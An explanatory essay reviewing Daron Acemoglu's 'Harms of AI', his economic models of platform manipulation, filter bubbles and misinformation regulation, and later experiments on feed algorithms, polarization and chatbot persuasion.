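# Acemoglu's "Harms of AI" on manipulation, echo chambers, surveillance and democracy

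## What the essay argues, and how it explains manipulation

*Harms of AI* is an essay by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the economic, political and social costs that artificial intelligence could bring if governments leave it unregulated. Acemoglu released it in August 2021, and it appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in July 2023. By then he had moved the mathematical models into an appendix. He wanted to describe the possible harms early because he thought some would be hard or even impossible to reverse once the technology had spread.

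In slides from October 2021, also titled *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu defined AI more narrowly than the term is used now, as machine learning and other statistical techniques that learn narrow tasks from very large data sets. Such a system uses patterns in past behavior to predict, for example, which video will keep a viewer watching or which customer is about to buy. ChatGPT came out a year later, so the essay is mainly about software that predicts and selects, rather than software that holds a conversation.

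Acemoglu sorts the harms of AI into three areas. One is the labor market, and the other two bear more directly on politics. The first of these, control of information, includes the loss of privacy, the unfair advantage of firms that hold the most data, and behavioral manipulation, in which a platform uses data to exploit biases that users do not recognize in themselves. The second, communication and democracy, includes echo chambers, where people communicate mostly with those who agree with them. (An echo chamber that a platform's algorithm creates is a filter bubble.) He feared that echo chambers would spread misinformation and polarize society. Misinformation here means content with misleading information or arguments, a broader category than demonstrably false "fake news". In his models, polarization means that beliefs or party positions move further from the middle, whereas surveys often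 measure hostility to the other side.

"Harms of AI" also raises three other political worries. People have less chance to build trust online than face to face, which favors broadcasting over informative exchange. Governments could use AI to monitor and suppress dissent. Automation could also weaken workers politically by making employers less dependent on them.

### The political argument

Acemoglu's argument starts with platforms and governments gathering so much data that they can predict what people will do, and one person's refusal to share does little to stop them. He illustrates this with two users whose data are very similar. The first cares little about privacy and sells her data cheaply, which lets the platform predict the second user's behavior as well, although the second user values her privacy highly. Since the second user has little left to protect, she also sells for almost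 nothing, and her data in turn expose the first user. The platform gets both sets of data at a price near zero, which reflects neither user's wishes. This is his answer to economists who say that people will only part with their data when the payment is worth it.

Those who hold the data and can make better predictions may have different interests from the people whose behavior they predict. A platform funded by advertising wants engagement because it brings in revenue, but users may prefer to be well informed or to log off. In a short version of the essay for the policy site VoxEU, Acemoglu blamed this business model for platforms' efforts to keep users "hooked". Similarly, citizens may want to organize a protest that their government would rather prevent.

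Acemoglu doubts that competition would help, although economists would normally expect a platform that treats its users badly to lose them to a better one. If there were more technology companies, they could all adopt the same business model, and he argues that in many of his cases more competition would make the harm worse. He therefore considers antitrust law insufficient and wants governments to directly regulate data collection and the use of data for manipulation, in some areas before the technology is widely used.

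Near the start of the essay, Acemoglu calls his arguments theoretical and says that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether the mechanisms matter in practice. He also calls AI hugely promising and its harms avoidable. He is bolder in the VoxEU article, where he argues that current AI technologies are more likely to bring adverse social consequences than the promised gains, and that social media appear already to have contributed to extremism and misinformation. A person can consistently believe that a harm is real while admitting that nobody has measured it well. But the models alone cannot support that belief, because they show only that a harm follows if certain assumptions hold, and someone still has to check whether they do.

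### A worked example of manipulation

Acemoglu acknowledges that advertising has always involved some manipulation, but he argues that AI may amplify it. His examples include the retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant and sent them disguised ads for baby products, and companies that estimate people's "prime vulnerability moments" and advertise impulse purchases at those times.

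The essay's model has two products and two periods. Suppose that a good product is worth 100 to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. The user's prior, or belief before seeing new evidence, is the probability that a product is good. (In Acemoglu's later models of online news, it is the probability that the right-wing side is correct.) The prior is 0.55 for product 1 and 0.50 for product 2. A good product always makes a good first impression. A bad one usually disappoints at once, but with probability 0.2 it seems good for a while. The user understands these odds and will pay whatever a product is worth on average, given their belief. But the platform knows from data on many similar customers that product 2 is bad and will seem good to this user at first. The user doesn't realize that the platform can know this.

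The platform charges 55 if it offers product 1 first. If the product makes a good impression, the user's belief that it is good rises to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2), or about 0.86, and the platform can charge 86 in the second period. If the product disappoints, the platform switches to product 2 and charges 50. By the essay's formulas, the platform expects to earn 55 + 0.55 × 86 + 0.45 × 50, or about 125.

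If the platform offers product 2 first, it can charge only 50, but this product is certain to make a good impression. The user's belief then rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.2), or about 0.83, and the platform charges 83 in the second period, earning 133 in total. Selling the worthless product first is more profitable because the user draws a reasonable but wrong conclusion from a good first experience.

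The same formulas give the user a gain of about 8 in the first case and a loss of about 83 in the second. Both figures are too favorable to the user because they omit payments for product 2. The loss of 83 omits the 50 the user paid for it in the first period, and the gain of 8 omits the 50 the user pays for it when product 1 disappoints, even though product 2 is worthless. With these payments included, the user loses about 15 in the first case and about 133 in the second, a wider gap than in the essay's figures.

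### Whether users would catch on

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues developed the full version of this model, with many products and no fixed end, in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2024). They call a bad product "glossy" while its faults are hidden. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ (rho), after which a user who keeps buying the product receives bad news about it at a rate γ (gamma). The platform always charges what the user believes the product is worth, so users with accurate beliefs break even on average. Users lose when the platform leads them to products that are worse than they believe, and gain when the products are better than they believe.

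Without AI, the platform and the user know the same things. The platform offers the product that the user rates most highly, and moves to the next when bad news arrives. With AI, the platform also knows from the outset which products are glossy. A glossy product is bad and the user will eventually find out, which gives the platform a reason to offer something else. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect. But the platform also has a reason to offer the glossy product, because no bad news will arrive for a while, and until it does the user's confidence, and so the price, will keep rising. This is the manipulation effect.

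The effect on users depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, the platform's extra knowledge raises its profits and leaves users better off. If it lasts, the platform still gains, but users lose more than the platform gains. Adding products can then make matters worse, provided that there are already enough of them and the user begins with similar beliefs about each, because a larger range gives the platform more chances to find a glossy one. So in the model, data collection harms users when the gloss lasts, as it may with mobile games, one of the paper's own examples, where attractive graphics and easy early wins can hide the cost of later purchases.

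The result also depends on users not learning anything from what the platform offers them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues note in a footnote that if users did learn from offers, they could treat any offer other than the product they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform could then make no use of its extra knowledge, even to help users. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the model for the Brookings Institution, treats users correcting their misunderstanding as equivalent to gloss that fades quickly. Much of the harm should therefore disappear if people come to understand what platforms know about them.

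Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues think that most users do not understand this today, and they leave open whether manipulation could persist once people are used to it. It might persist in algorithmic feeds, where a platform's predictions choose and order the posts. Users in the model can spot a suspicious offer because they have a clear ranking of the products and notice when the platform departs from it. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such ranking of the next hundred posts, and general distrust of the platform would not tell them which post to distrust. However, the model's users learn only from their own purchases, while real customers also read reviews and may be put off a product by other people's complaints before buying it.

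Based on this diagnosis, the paper proposes that governments limit firms to the data they need for a declared purpose, require them to tell users how they use that data, and support new platforms that can credibly commit to different practices. The last proposal gives competition from such platforms a larger role than the essay did.

### From shoppers to voters

Gloss seems likely to last a long time in politics. A shopper finds out fairly soon whether a blender works, but a voter may wait years to see the effects of a policy, and even then may not know what caused them.

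Acemoglu came to the subject of politics through a model of advertising. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) divided users into naive users, who think digital ads are more informative than they are, and sophisticated users, who judge them correctly. A platform can earn money from subscriptions or from ads. With ads, naive users become too optimistic about the advertised product and buy too much of it. Sophisticated users suffer as well, because the extra demand raises the price for everyone. Competition does not solve the problem in this model, because digital ads weaken competition among both the firms that advertise and the platforms that carry the ads. A tax on digital ads can help.

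*AI and Social Media* (2025), by Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius, applies this reasoning to elections and makes a separate argument about filter bubbles. Parties take the place of firms, and voters may again be naive or sophisticated. When two parties compete, each has reason to pay for ads that could win over naive voters, and neither can safely let the other advertise alone. Their spending makes targeted advertising more profitable for the platform than subscriptions. The ads polarize the electorate, which leads the parties to move further apart. Sophisticated voters are not taken in by the ads but still have to choose between more extreme parties. When one party dominates, it has little need to win votes with ads, and the platform earns more by charging users a subscription.

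The result is uncomfortable because the competition between parties that makes a democracy work also funds the manipulation. But it holds only if parties spend enough to change a platform's choice of business model, which is a strong assumption for a company that sells most of its ads to businesses. The argument explains why platforms sell targeted political ads more convincingly than it explains why they rely on advertising in the first place.

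### How much AI can change people's minds

Both models assume that platforms can shift what people believe. Researchers have since tested whether AI can do this, mostly with chatbots, which the essay did not foresee. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. If so, the ads in Acemoglu's models are no longer the most persuasive tool a party can buy.

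Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) make the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

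Ordinary online workers moved opinion 4.7 points further than the control conversation did. The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers moved it 7.2 points further. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points further, even though they had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In a later experiment on real donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

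The reason the AI was more persuasive than the debaters matters for Acemoglu's argument. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached on its methods. They conclude that the AI persuades more by supplying more information faster. Coaching complicates this explanation a little, since it led debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation without making them significantly more persuasive.

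Acemoglu argues that a platform's power comes from knowing an individual user's weaknesses. The evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and another in which personalization had only small effects and the number of facts mattered more. These experiments show that AI can change political opinions on a large scale, but not that it does so by exploiting biases people fail to notice in themselves.

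## Why a platform might build echo chambers

Acemoglu's argument about echo chambers comes from a model in which misinformation spreads even though every user reasons perfectly, so it does not require platforms to exploit anyone's hidden biases. He built the model with Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius, and "Harms of AI" uses their first version, from 2021. They later rewrote it, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the final version in its 2024 volume.

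### How users decide what to share

In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2023) model how a single news article passes from user to user. The article supports either the left-wing or the right-wing side of a question, and one side is correct. Users can see which side the article takes and how reliable it looks from signs such as its source and headline, but they cannot see whether it is truthful.

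How far users trust the article therefore depends on their priors. Suppose an article has a one-in-three chance of being truthful, truthful articles always support the correct side, and misinformation supports either side with equal probability. For a user whose prior that the right-wing side is correct is 3/4, the chance of a truthful right-wing article is 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and the chance of right-wing misinformation is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. The probability that a right-wing article is truthful is 1/4 divided by the sum of the two, which is 3/7. The same calculation for a user whose prior is 1/4 gives 1/5. Both users reason correctly about the same article, but the first trusts it about twice as much as the second.

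Each user then shares, ignores or dislikes the article. Disliking covers any public criticism, such as a downvote or a disparaging comment, and is worth the effort only if the article is misinformation. Sharing benefits the user if the article is truthful and harms them if it is not. The user also gains each time someone reshares the article and loses each time someone dislikes it. As a result, people who strongly agree with an article tend to share it, people who strongly disagree tend to dislike it, and those in between ignore it. Users also have more to gain from sharing an article when they expect others to reshare it, an effect economists call strategic complementarity.

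### Why the platform separates users

The platform wants as many users as possible to share articles, because this maximizes its advertising revenue. For each article, the platform chooses who sees it first and how likely one user's share is to reach any other user. These choices let it set the level of homophily, the degree to which content passes between people of similar views.

Homophily encourages sharing by making users less afraid of being called out, since their audience agrees with them, but it also limits sharing by keeping an article from circulating beyond one group. The paper's worked example illustrates the first effect. Half the users have a prior of 3/4 and half have a prior of 1/4. Sharing a truthful article has a payoff of 1, sharing misinformation has a payoff of -1, and reshares by the entire population would add another 1/2. Dislikes reduce the payoff by as much as reshares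 increase it.

A right-wing user who thinks the article has a 3/7 chance of being true expects to lose 1/7 from sharing it, before counting anyone's reaction. If the platform connects everyone, reshares from the right and dislikes from the left cancel out, so the user doesn't share it. If the platform hides the article from the left, half the population reshares it and nobody dislikes it. Those reshares are worth 1/4 to the user, who now expects to gain about 0.11 by sharing. Right-wing users therefore share an article that they think is more likely false than true.

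The platform gains less from separating users when an article is reliable, because few users would dislike it and separation would limit its circulation. The main theorem gives a single reliability threshold. Below it, the most profitable network is a filter bubble, in which the users most opposed to the article are in one group and everyone else is in another, with no links between the two. Above the threshold, the platform connects everyone. As a result, the most left-wing user sees every left-wing article but only the right-wing articles that pass the threshold, and the reverse holds for the most right-wing user. This exact result holds only if the platform can sort users accurately by ideology. A platform with poorer data would still usually favor links between like-minded people, but it might not cut other links entirely.

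Polarization raises the threshold, so the platform puts more articles into bubbles. Divisive content, on which people with different priors disagree more sharply, has the same effect. In both cases a mixed audience would produce more dislikes, so the platform has more reason to avoid one.

The model also implies that unreliable articles spread less than reliable ones, other things being equal. This seems to conflict with a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, which found that falsehoods spread farther and faster than true stories. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that unreliable articles are often sensational, and they cite research in which misinformation had no advantage once sensationalism was taken into account. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that the success of falsehoods is not by itself evidence of filter bubbles.

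### The version in the essay

In the 2021 version of the model, users could share an article, drop it, or take the trouble to fact-check it. They were careful because someone who received the article later might check it and expose them. In the lecture slides *Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2021) found that the platform's choice depended on how extreme the available articles were. If all of them were moderate, the platform would check articles until it found a truthful one, label it, and have no need for a filter bubble. If some were extreme enough, it would pick the most extreme article, leave it unchecked and show it only to sympathetic users. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers gave wedding photos and cooking videos as examples of content that gives a platform little reason to build a bubble.

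The newer model replaces fact-checks, which establish whether an article is false, with dislikes, which only show that somebody thinks it is. A mixed audience would therefore be as hostile to a true article from an obscure source as to a false one. Breaking up echo chambers would then also hold back some accurate news, which is easy to overlook when the essay describes cross-party scrutiny as a safeguard.

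### How regulation can backfire

Acemoglu and colleagues judge regulation by whether it brings people's beliefs closer to the truth. Unreliable articles do harm partly by taking attention away from better sources offline. They examine four policies, and each can fail because the platform and its users adapt.

The simplest regulation is to remove misinformation before anyone sees it. Users know about the policy and reasonably trust the remaining articles more, which is called the implied truth effect. In the worked example, an article reaches half the users when nothing is removed. If the regulator removes 20% of misinformation, the platform keeps its filter bubble and the average reach of misinformation falls to 40%. If the regulator removes 30%, users on both sides trust the remaining articles enough for the platform to drop the filter bubble and show them to everyone, and the reach of misinformation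 rises to 70%. Removing 60% brings it back down to 40%, even though the platform still shows the remaining articles to everyone. A regulator that can remove only a moderate share of misinformation may therefore do better by removing less than it could.

The example seems to have the platform switch to an open network slightly too early. Disliking an article lowers a user's payoff by 2/3 and raises it by 1 if the article is misinformation. When the regulator removes 30%, a left-wing user would gain about 0.03 from sharing along with everyone else, but about 0.07 from disliking. By these payoffs, the platform has nothing to gain from opening the network until removal reaches 35%. The policy still backfires between 35% and 50%, a narrower range than in the example.

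A second policy makes platforms reveal an article's sources, such as the medical study behind a claim, which gives each user some chance of spotting misinformation. When this policy works well, it is better than removal with the same success rate, because many people check independently. When it works only moderately well, users rely too much on the people before them. In the paper's example, each user has a 3/16 chance of spotting misinformation. The platform sends the article to two users, one after the other, then to everyone else at once. The others know that two people have already had a chance to catch any misinformation, so they share the article. On average, about 54% of users share a piece of misinformation, compared with 50% under no policy and 41% if the regulator removed misinformation at the same rate.

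The 2021 slides contain a simpler example of the same problem. Half of articles come from reputable sources, which are truthful 90% of the time, and half from sketchy ones, which are truthful 50% of the time. If users cannot see the source, over 90% check before sharing, and about 3% of articles are false and go unchecked. If they can see it, everyone checks the sketchy articles and nobody checks the reputable ones, so the share of articles that are false and unchecked rises to 5%.

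The third option is a performance target, which caps misinformation as a proportion of everything users share. A moderate cap leads the platform to remove some misinformation. But the regulator's audits catch only some violations, so if the cap is very strict, the platform may earn more by ignoring it and risking a fine. Stricter targets therefore need better audits or larger penalties.

Finally, a regulator could limit homophily by capping how much more likely content is to travel within a group than between groups. For unreliable articles, the paper proves that this helps as long as the cap is not too tight. A very tight cap might not help, because mixing people also gives an article a larger audience. For reliable articles, the regulator should leave the network alone, because the platform already connects everyone. This policy is more demanding than "show people both sides" because someone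 has to judge which articles are unreliable, and on political questions that judgment will be disputed.

### From echo chambers to elections

*AI and Social Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, adds political parties to the model. Filter bubbles give voters more news that supports their own side, voters become more polarized, and parties respond with more extreme positions. Unlike the chapter's argument about political ads, this one does not depend on any voters being naive.

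When articles are of middling reliability, only the most extreme voters change their views. The median voters on the left and right keep theirs, but both parties still shift toward the extremes. A survey that followed typical supporters of each party would find that social media had no effect on their opinions, even though the parties had become more extreme. This result depends on parties responding to the most extreme voters. In the textbook model of elections, where two parties compete for the median voter, a shift among only those voters at the extremes would not change the parties' positions.

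The book that contains this chapter also prints a response by a political scientist, Tucker's *Comment*, but it discusses the earlier paper on digital ads and subscriptions. The book's editors, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, explain in their *Introduction* that the paper presented at their conference was "related but distinct" from the chapter they printed. Some of Tucker's questions apply to both. One is whether party loyalty works like brand loyalty. If it makes the most extreme voters almost certain of their views already, one-sided news can do little to move them further. Another is where political support for the proposed policies would come from.

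### When gossip replaces politics

The essay separately argues that distrust can discourage people from sharing political news online. People can pass on either political news or gossip. Sharing political news is rewarding when it persuades someone, but listeners give it less weight if they suspect that the sender is an extremist. If persuading someone is worth 3 and gossip is worth 1, people share political news only while the suspected share of extremists is below 0.2, and above that they switch to gossip. Acemoglu thinks this shift is more likely online, where trust is harder to build.

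The problem in the gossip model is almost the opposite of the echo chamber problem. Users in the echo chamber model share too much political content because they expect their audience to agree, while users in the gossip model share too little because they expect their audience to doubt them. The first could be true among political allies and the second among strangers. But people probably distrust their allies less, so a filter bubble might ease the distrust in the gossip model while also removing the criticism that limits misinformation. A policy of mixing audiences could then reduce both false news and political conversation.

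### How much depends on the assumptions

Real users do not reason perfectly, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that confirmation bias and outrage play a major role online. They treat perfect reasoning as a benchmark and expect the forces they describe to persist among biased users, for whom misinformation can be more damaging. Their expectation seems right for confirmation bias, which would make people trust agreeable articles even more. Outrage is harder to reconcile with their account, because someone who enjoys angering opponents will share more when opponents are watching.

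Users in the model also know how the algorithm distributes each article. A user who did not know that the platform was hiding a post from critics would have no reason to be less careful with it. Users might learn this from experience if their posts never drew criticism, but the model does not include such learning.

Another assumption is that the platform completely controls who sees what. In a draft of *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2022), the network reflected users' friends as well as the algorithm. The published version leaves friends out. According to a footnote, both matter in practice, but the network should be interpreted as the routes that platform recommendations open up. That interpretation suits a feed of recommended videos better than a feed of posts from friends.

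The omission matters more in the 2025 chapter, which uses a fully connected network to represent a world without AI. People choose like-minded friends even without an algorithm, as the three researchers pointed out on VoxEU. Comparing a filter bubble with a fully connected world therefore attributes to AI some separation that users would have created anyway. A better baseline would be the network people form on their own.

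Users in the published model also draw no conclusions from articles they are not shown. This assumption appears to matter less here than in Acemoglu's model of manipulation, where similar inferences could have prevented the manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues report in a footnote that their results on regulation still hold when users do draw such conclusions.

Other theorists make different assumptions about users and platforms. In a 2020 model by Papanastasiou, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, users can make the effort to check an article, but they have less reason to do so if others have already checked it. The platform wants to limit misinformation, and the model does not include echo chambers. Kranton and McAdams (2022) study how much misinformation its producers make depending on how connected users are, without considering the platform's algorithm. Acemoglu and colleagues defend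 their approach by citing evidence that encouragement from peers leads people to post more, and by arguing that companies such as Facebook cared far more about engagement than accuracy, at least before regulators pressured them.

The disagreement with Papanastasiou comes partly from different assumptions about what users can do. In the 2021 version, users could fact-check articles, so they tended to rely on earlier checkers but also feared later ones. The results on homophily required the fear to outweigh the reliance. Dropping fact-checking made the later theorem cleaner, but when a provenance policy lets users check articles again, they again rely on earlier checkers, and this makes the policy backfire.

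The most doubtful assumption may be that the platform values only sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that clicking and lingering on a post are also engagement, but they consider sharing the best stand-in for all of them. But a dislike in their model can be an angry comment, and people who write angry comments still see ads. If arguments keep users on the site longer than agreement does, the platform may earn more by showing an unreliable article to the people most likely to object to it.

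## What experiments show about feeds, misinformation and polarization

Acemoglu's case against algorithmic feeds depends on four claims: feeds narrow what people see, false content spreads widely as a result, this changes people's beliefs or makes them more hostile to the other side, and removing the algorithm would help. Researchers have tested all four on real platforms, mostly since he wrote the essay, and found much stronger support for some than for others.

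### Whether feeds narrow what people see

Acemoglu relied on a 2021 experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, who offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show users posts from outlets with opposing political views, even when they had subscribed to those outlets.

Later studies of Facebook support this finding. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that like-minded sources supplied most of what American adults saw on the platform in 2020. People choose many of those sources themselves, but the algorithm also increases their exposure to like-minded content. Guess and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that Facebook users who were given a chronological feed saw more content from moderate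 friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

On X, formerly Twitter, by contrast, the algorithm showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed did, though still a small one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in each type of feed. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. The algorithm also showed users of both parties more posts from activists on their own side. Gauthier and colleagues add that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles. The first claim fits Facebook in 2020 reasonably well, but not platforms in general very well.

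### How much false content people see

Acemoglu cited a 2018 study of how falsehoods spread, in which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had rated true or false. We cannot use the study to estimate how much false news an ordinary user sees, because fact-checkers pick stories that have already attracted suspicion.

Most people seem to see little misinformation online. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a fringe motivated to seek it out. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, but Budak is one of them, so this is not independent confirmation. People also spend little of their time online on politics of any kind. In *News Consumption in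 the Digital Age*, Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) cite smartphone data from the 2024 US election in which the median participant saw election-related terms for 21 seconds a day.

It is also unclear whether algorithms expose people to more misinformation. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, people saw more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram when they had a chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, during the experiment, which reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those months, but the algorithm was unusually strict, and an ordinary one might have done worse. Facebook's algorithm has since changed again, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports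 that news became harder to see.

Acemoglu has two good replies to the argument that misinformation is rare. His definition covers misleading content as well as false content, and misleading content may do more damage. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated in 2024 that vaccine-skeptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine 46 times as much as flagged posts did. Many of the unflagged posts were accurate but misleading.

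Acemoglu could also reply that his model predicts a small, concentrated audience, since filter bubbles keep unreliable articles among people who already agree with them. In his 2025 chapter with Ozdaglar and Siderius, parties move apart even when only the most extreme voters change their minds. But this reply works only if the content changes those voters' minds, and people who seek out false stories may already have been convinced.

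### Whether feeds change opinions or hostility

Experiments usually measure hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth toward a political party from 0 to 100. Academics working with Meta ran the largest tests during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, and also found no measurable effect on hostility, extreme views or belief in false claims. That experiment is the most direct test so far of whether echo chambers polarize people, and its result counts against Acemoglu's argument.

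Gauthier and colleagues caution that turning an algorithm off does not reverse the effect of turning it on if people have already picked up habits from it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, and switching it off did not change their political attitudes.

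Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinion to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and sample size is unlikely to be the reason, because that group was three times as large.

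The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, which seems to explain the result, since those accounts would keep appearing after a return to the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The main weakness is that people in the two starting groups had chosen their own feeds. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but people who deliberately select a chronological feed may differ in ways that surveys don't record.

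Even so, this only partly supports Acemoglu. It shows that a feed can change opinions, which the Meta studies did not show. But hostility did not change, and opinions moved in one direction, mostly among Republicans and independents. In Acemoglu's model, the platform pushes the two sides apart by building a bubble for each, which is a different danger from an algorithm that favors one side.

The experiments that did change hostility altered the feed's content more precisely. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version published in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered posts on X without the company's help. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices,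 and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so we can't tell from it whether the change lasted.

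Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives, which either favored constructive posts, replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes, or added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences online.

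*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account, suggests that the Meta experiments found nothing because they tested different changes. Showing people more content from the other side differs from showing them more content that both sides find worthwhile. It also puts the effect in Levy's Facebook experiment at 0.96 degrees. These three experiments make it hard to argue that feeds have no influence on hostility, but the effects are small, and two of them come from adding or promoting content that the platform would not have chosen.

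### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments change the feeds of only a few people. If a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, politicians and journalists might adapt their writing to it, and people who had become less hostile might share less hostile material with their friends. Stray's team therefore expects a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, especially since their extension could not change feeds on phones.

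They may be right, but the effect of a full rollout need not be much larger. *The Economics of Social Media* (Aridor, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nudges to post on a Chinese video platform. Including the effect of each user's activity on other users raised the estimated increase in posting by only 8%. Nobody knows whether political hostility spreads similarly. People could also express their outrage elsewhere if one platform suppressed it.

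In Acemoglu's misinformation model, users share dubious articles because the platform shows their posts to a friendly audience. The experiments changed what participants saw but not who saw their posts, so they could not test whether people become more careful when critics are watching. Testing that would require a platform to assign whole networks of users to different levels of homophily and measure what they share.

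### Acemoglu's proposal to remove algorithmic feeds

In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu proposed a rule requiring social media to show people only posts from friends, neighbors and outlets they have chosen, in chronological order. He said that TikTok could not exist under such a rule. In an August 14 Bloomberg interview, reported by the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026), he said that Facebook would still work, though its finances would change.

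Acemoglu calls himself a free speech absolutist and argues that the rule is consistent with this. He thinks people should be able to say whatever they want, but that a company using their words to exploit other people's weaknesses is manipulating those people, which free speech does not protect. Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts the podcast, objected that printing presses had spread Marx and Lenin with far worse consequences, yet we protect publishers. Acemoglu answered that societies had learned to live with books, whereas an algorithm can find one person's weakness and exploit it. He said he might change his mind in ten years if education and social norms caught up.

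His answer relies on the claim that platforms succeed by exploiting individual weaknesses, but the evidence on personalized persuasion is mixed. The legal distinction has more support. According to PPC Land, a federal judge ruled on August 5, 2026, that ranking posts by predicted engagement is not editorial judgment. The case was a challenge to a California law on design for minors.

A chronological feed would probably be less hostile. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*. They found that its algorithm showed users more emotional posts attacking the other side than a chronological feed would, and that users said these posts made them feel worse. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports an experiment on Bluesky in which 2,000 American partisans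 spent eight weeks with one of three feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), ranking by engagement amplified toxic political content, and people with a chronological feed saw less of it without enjoying the platform less. On X, a chronological feed would also contain more news. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded and 11% of the algorithmic ones.

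But the experiments on Meta's platforms suggest that people would also see more untrustworthy content. Neither those experiments nor the X study found that removing the algorithm changed the opinions of people already used to it. The rule might do more for people who join later, because they would never receive the algorithm's suggestions about whom to follow. Acemoglu's case for acting before habits form is stronger here than his case for undoing damage already done.

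A ban on ranking would also rule out the rankings that reduced hostility. The methods tested by Stray and colleagues and by Piccardi's team are algorithms, as is the third feed in the Bluesky experiment, which gave less weight to extreme users and did about as well as the chronological feed. A government could instead require platforms to use rankings of this kind, but then it would have to decide which posts count as constructive. An advantage of Acemoglu's rule is that the government would not have to make that decision.

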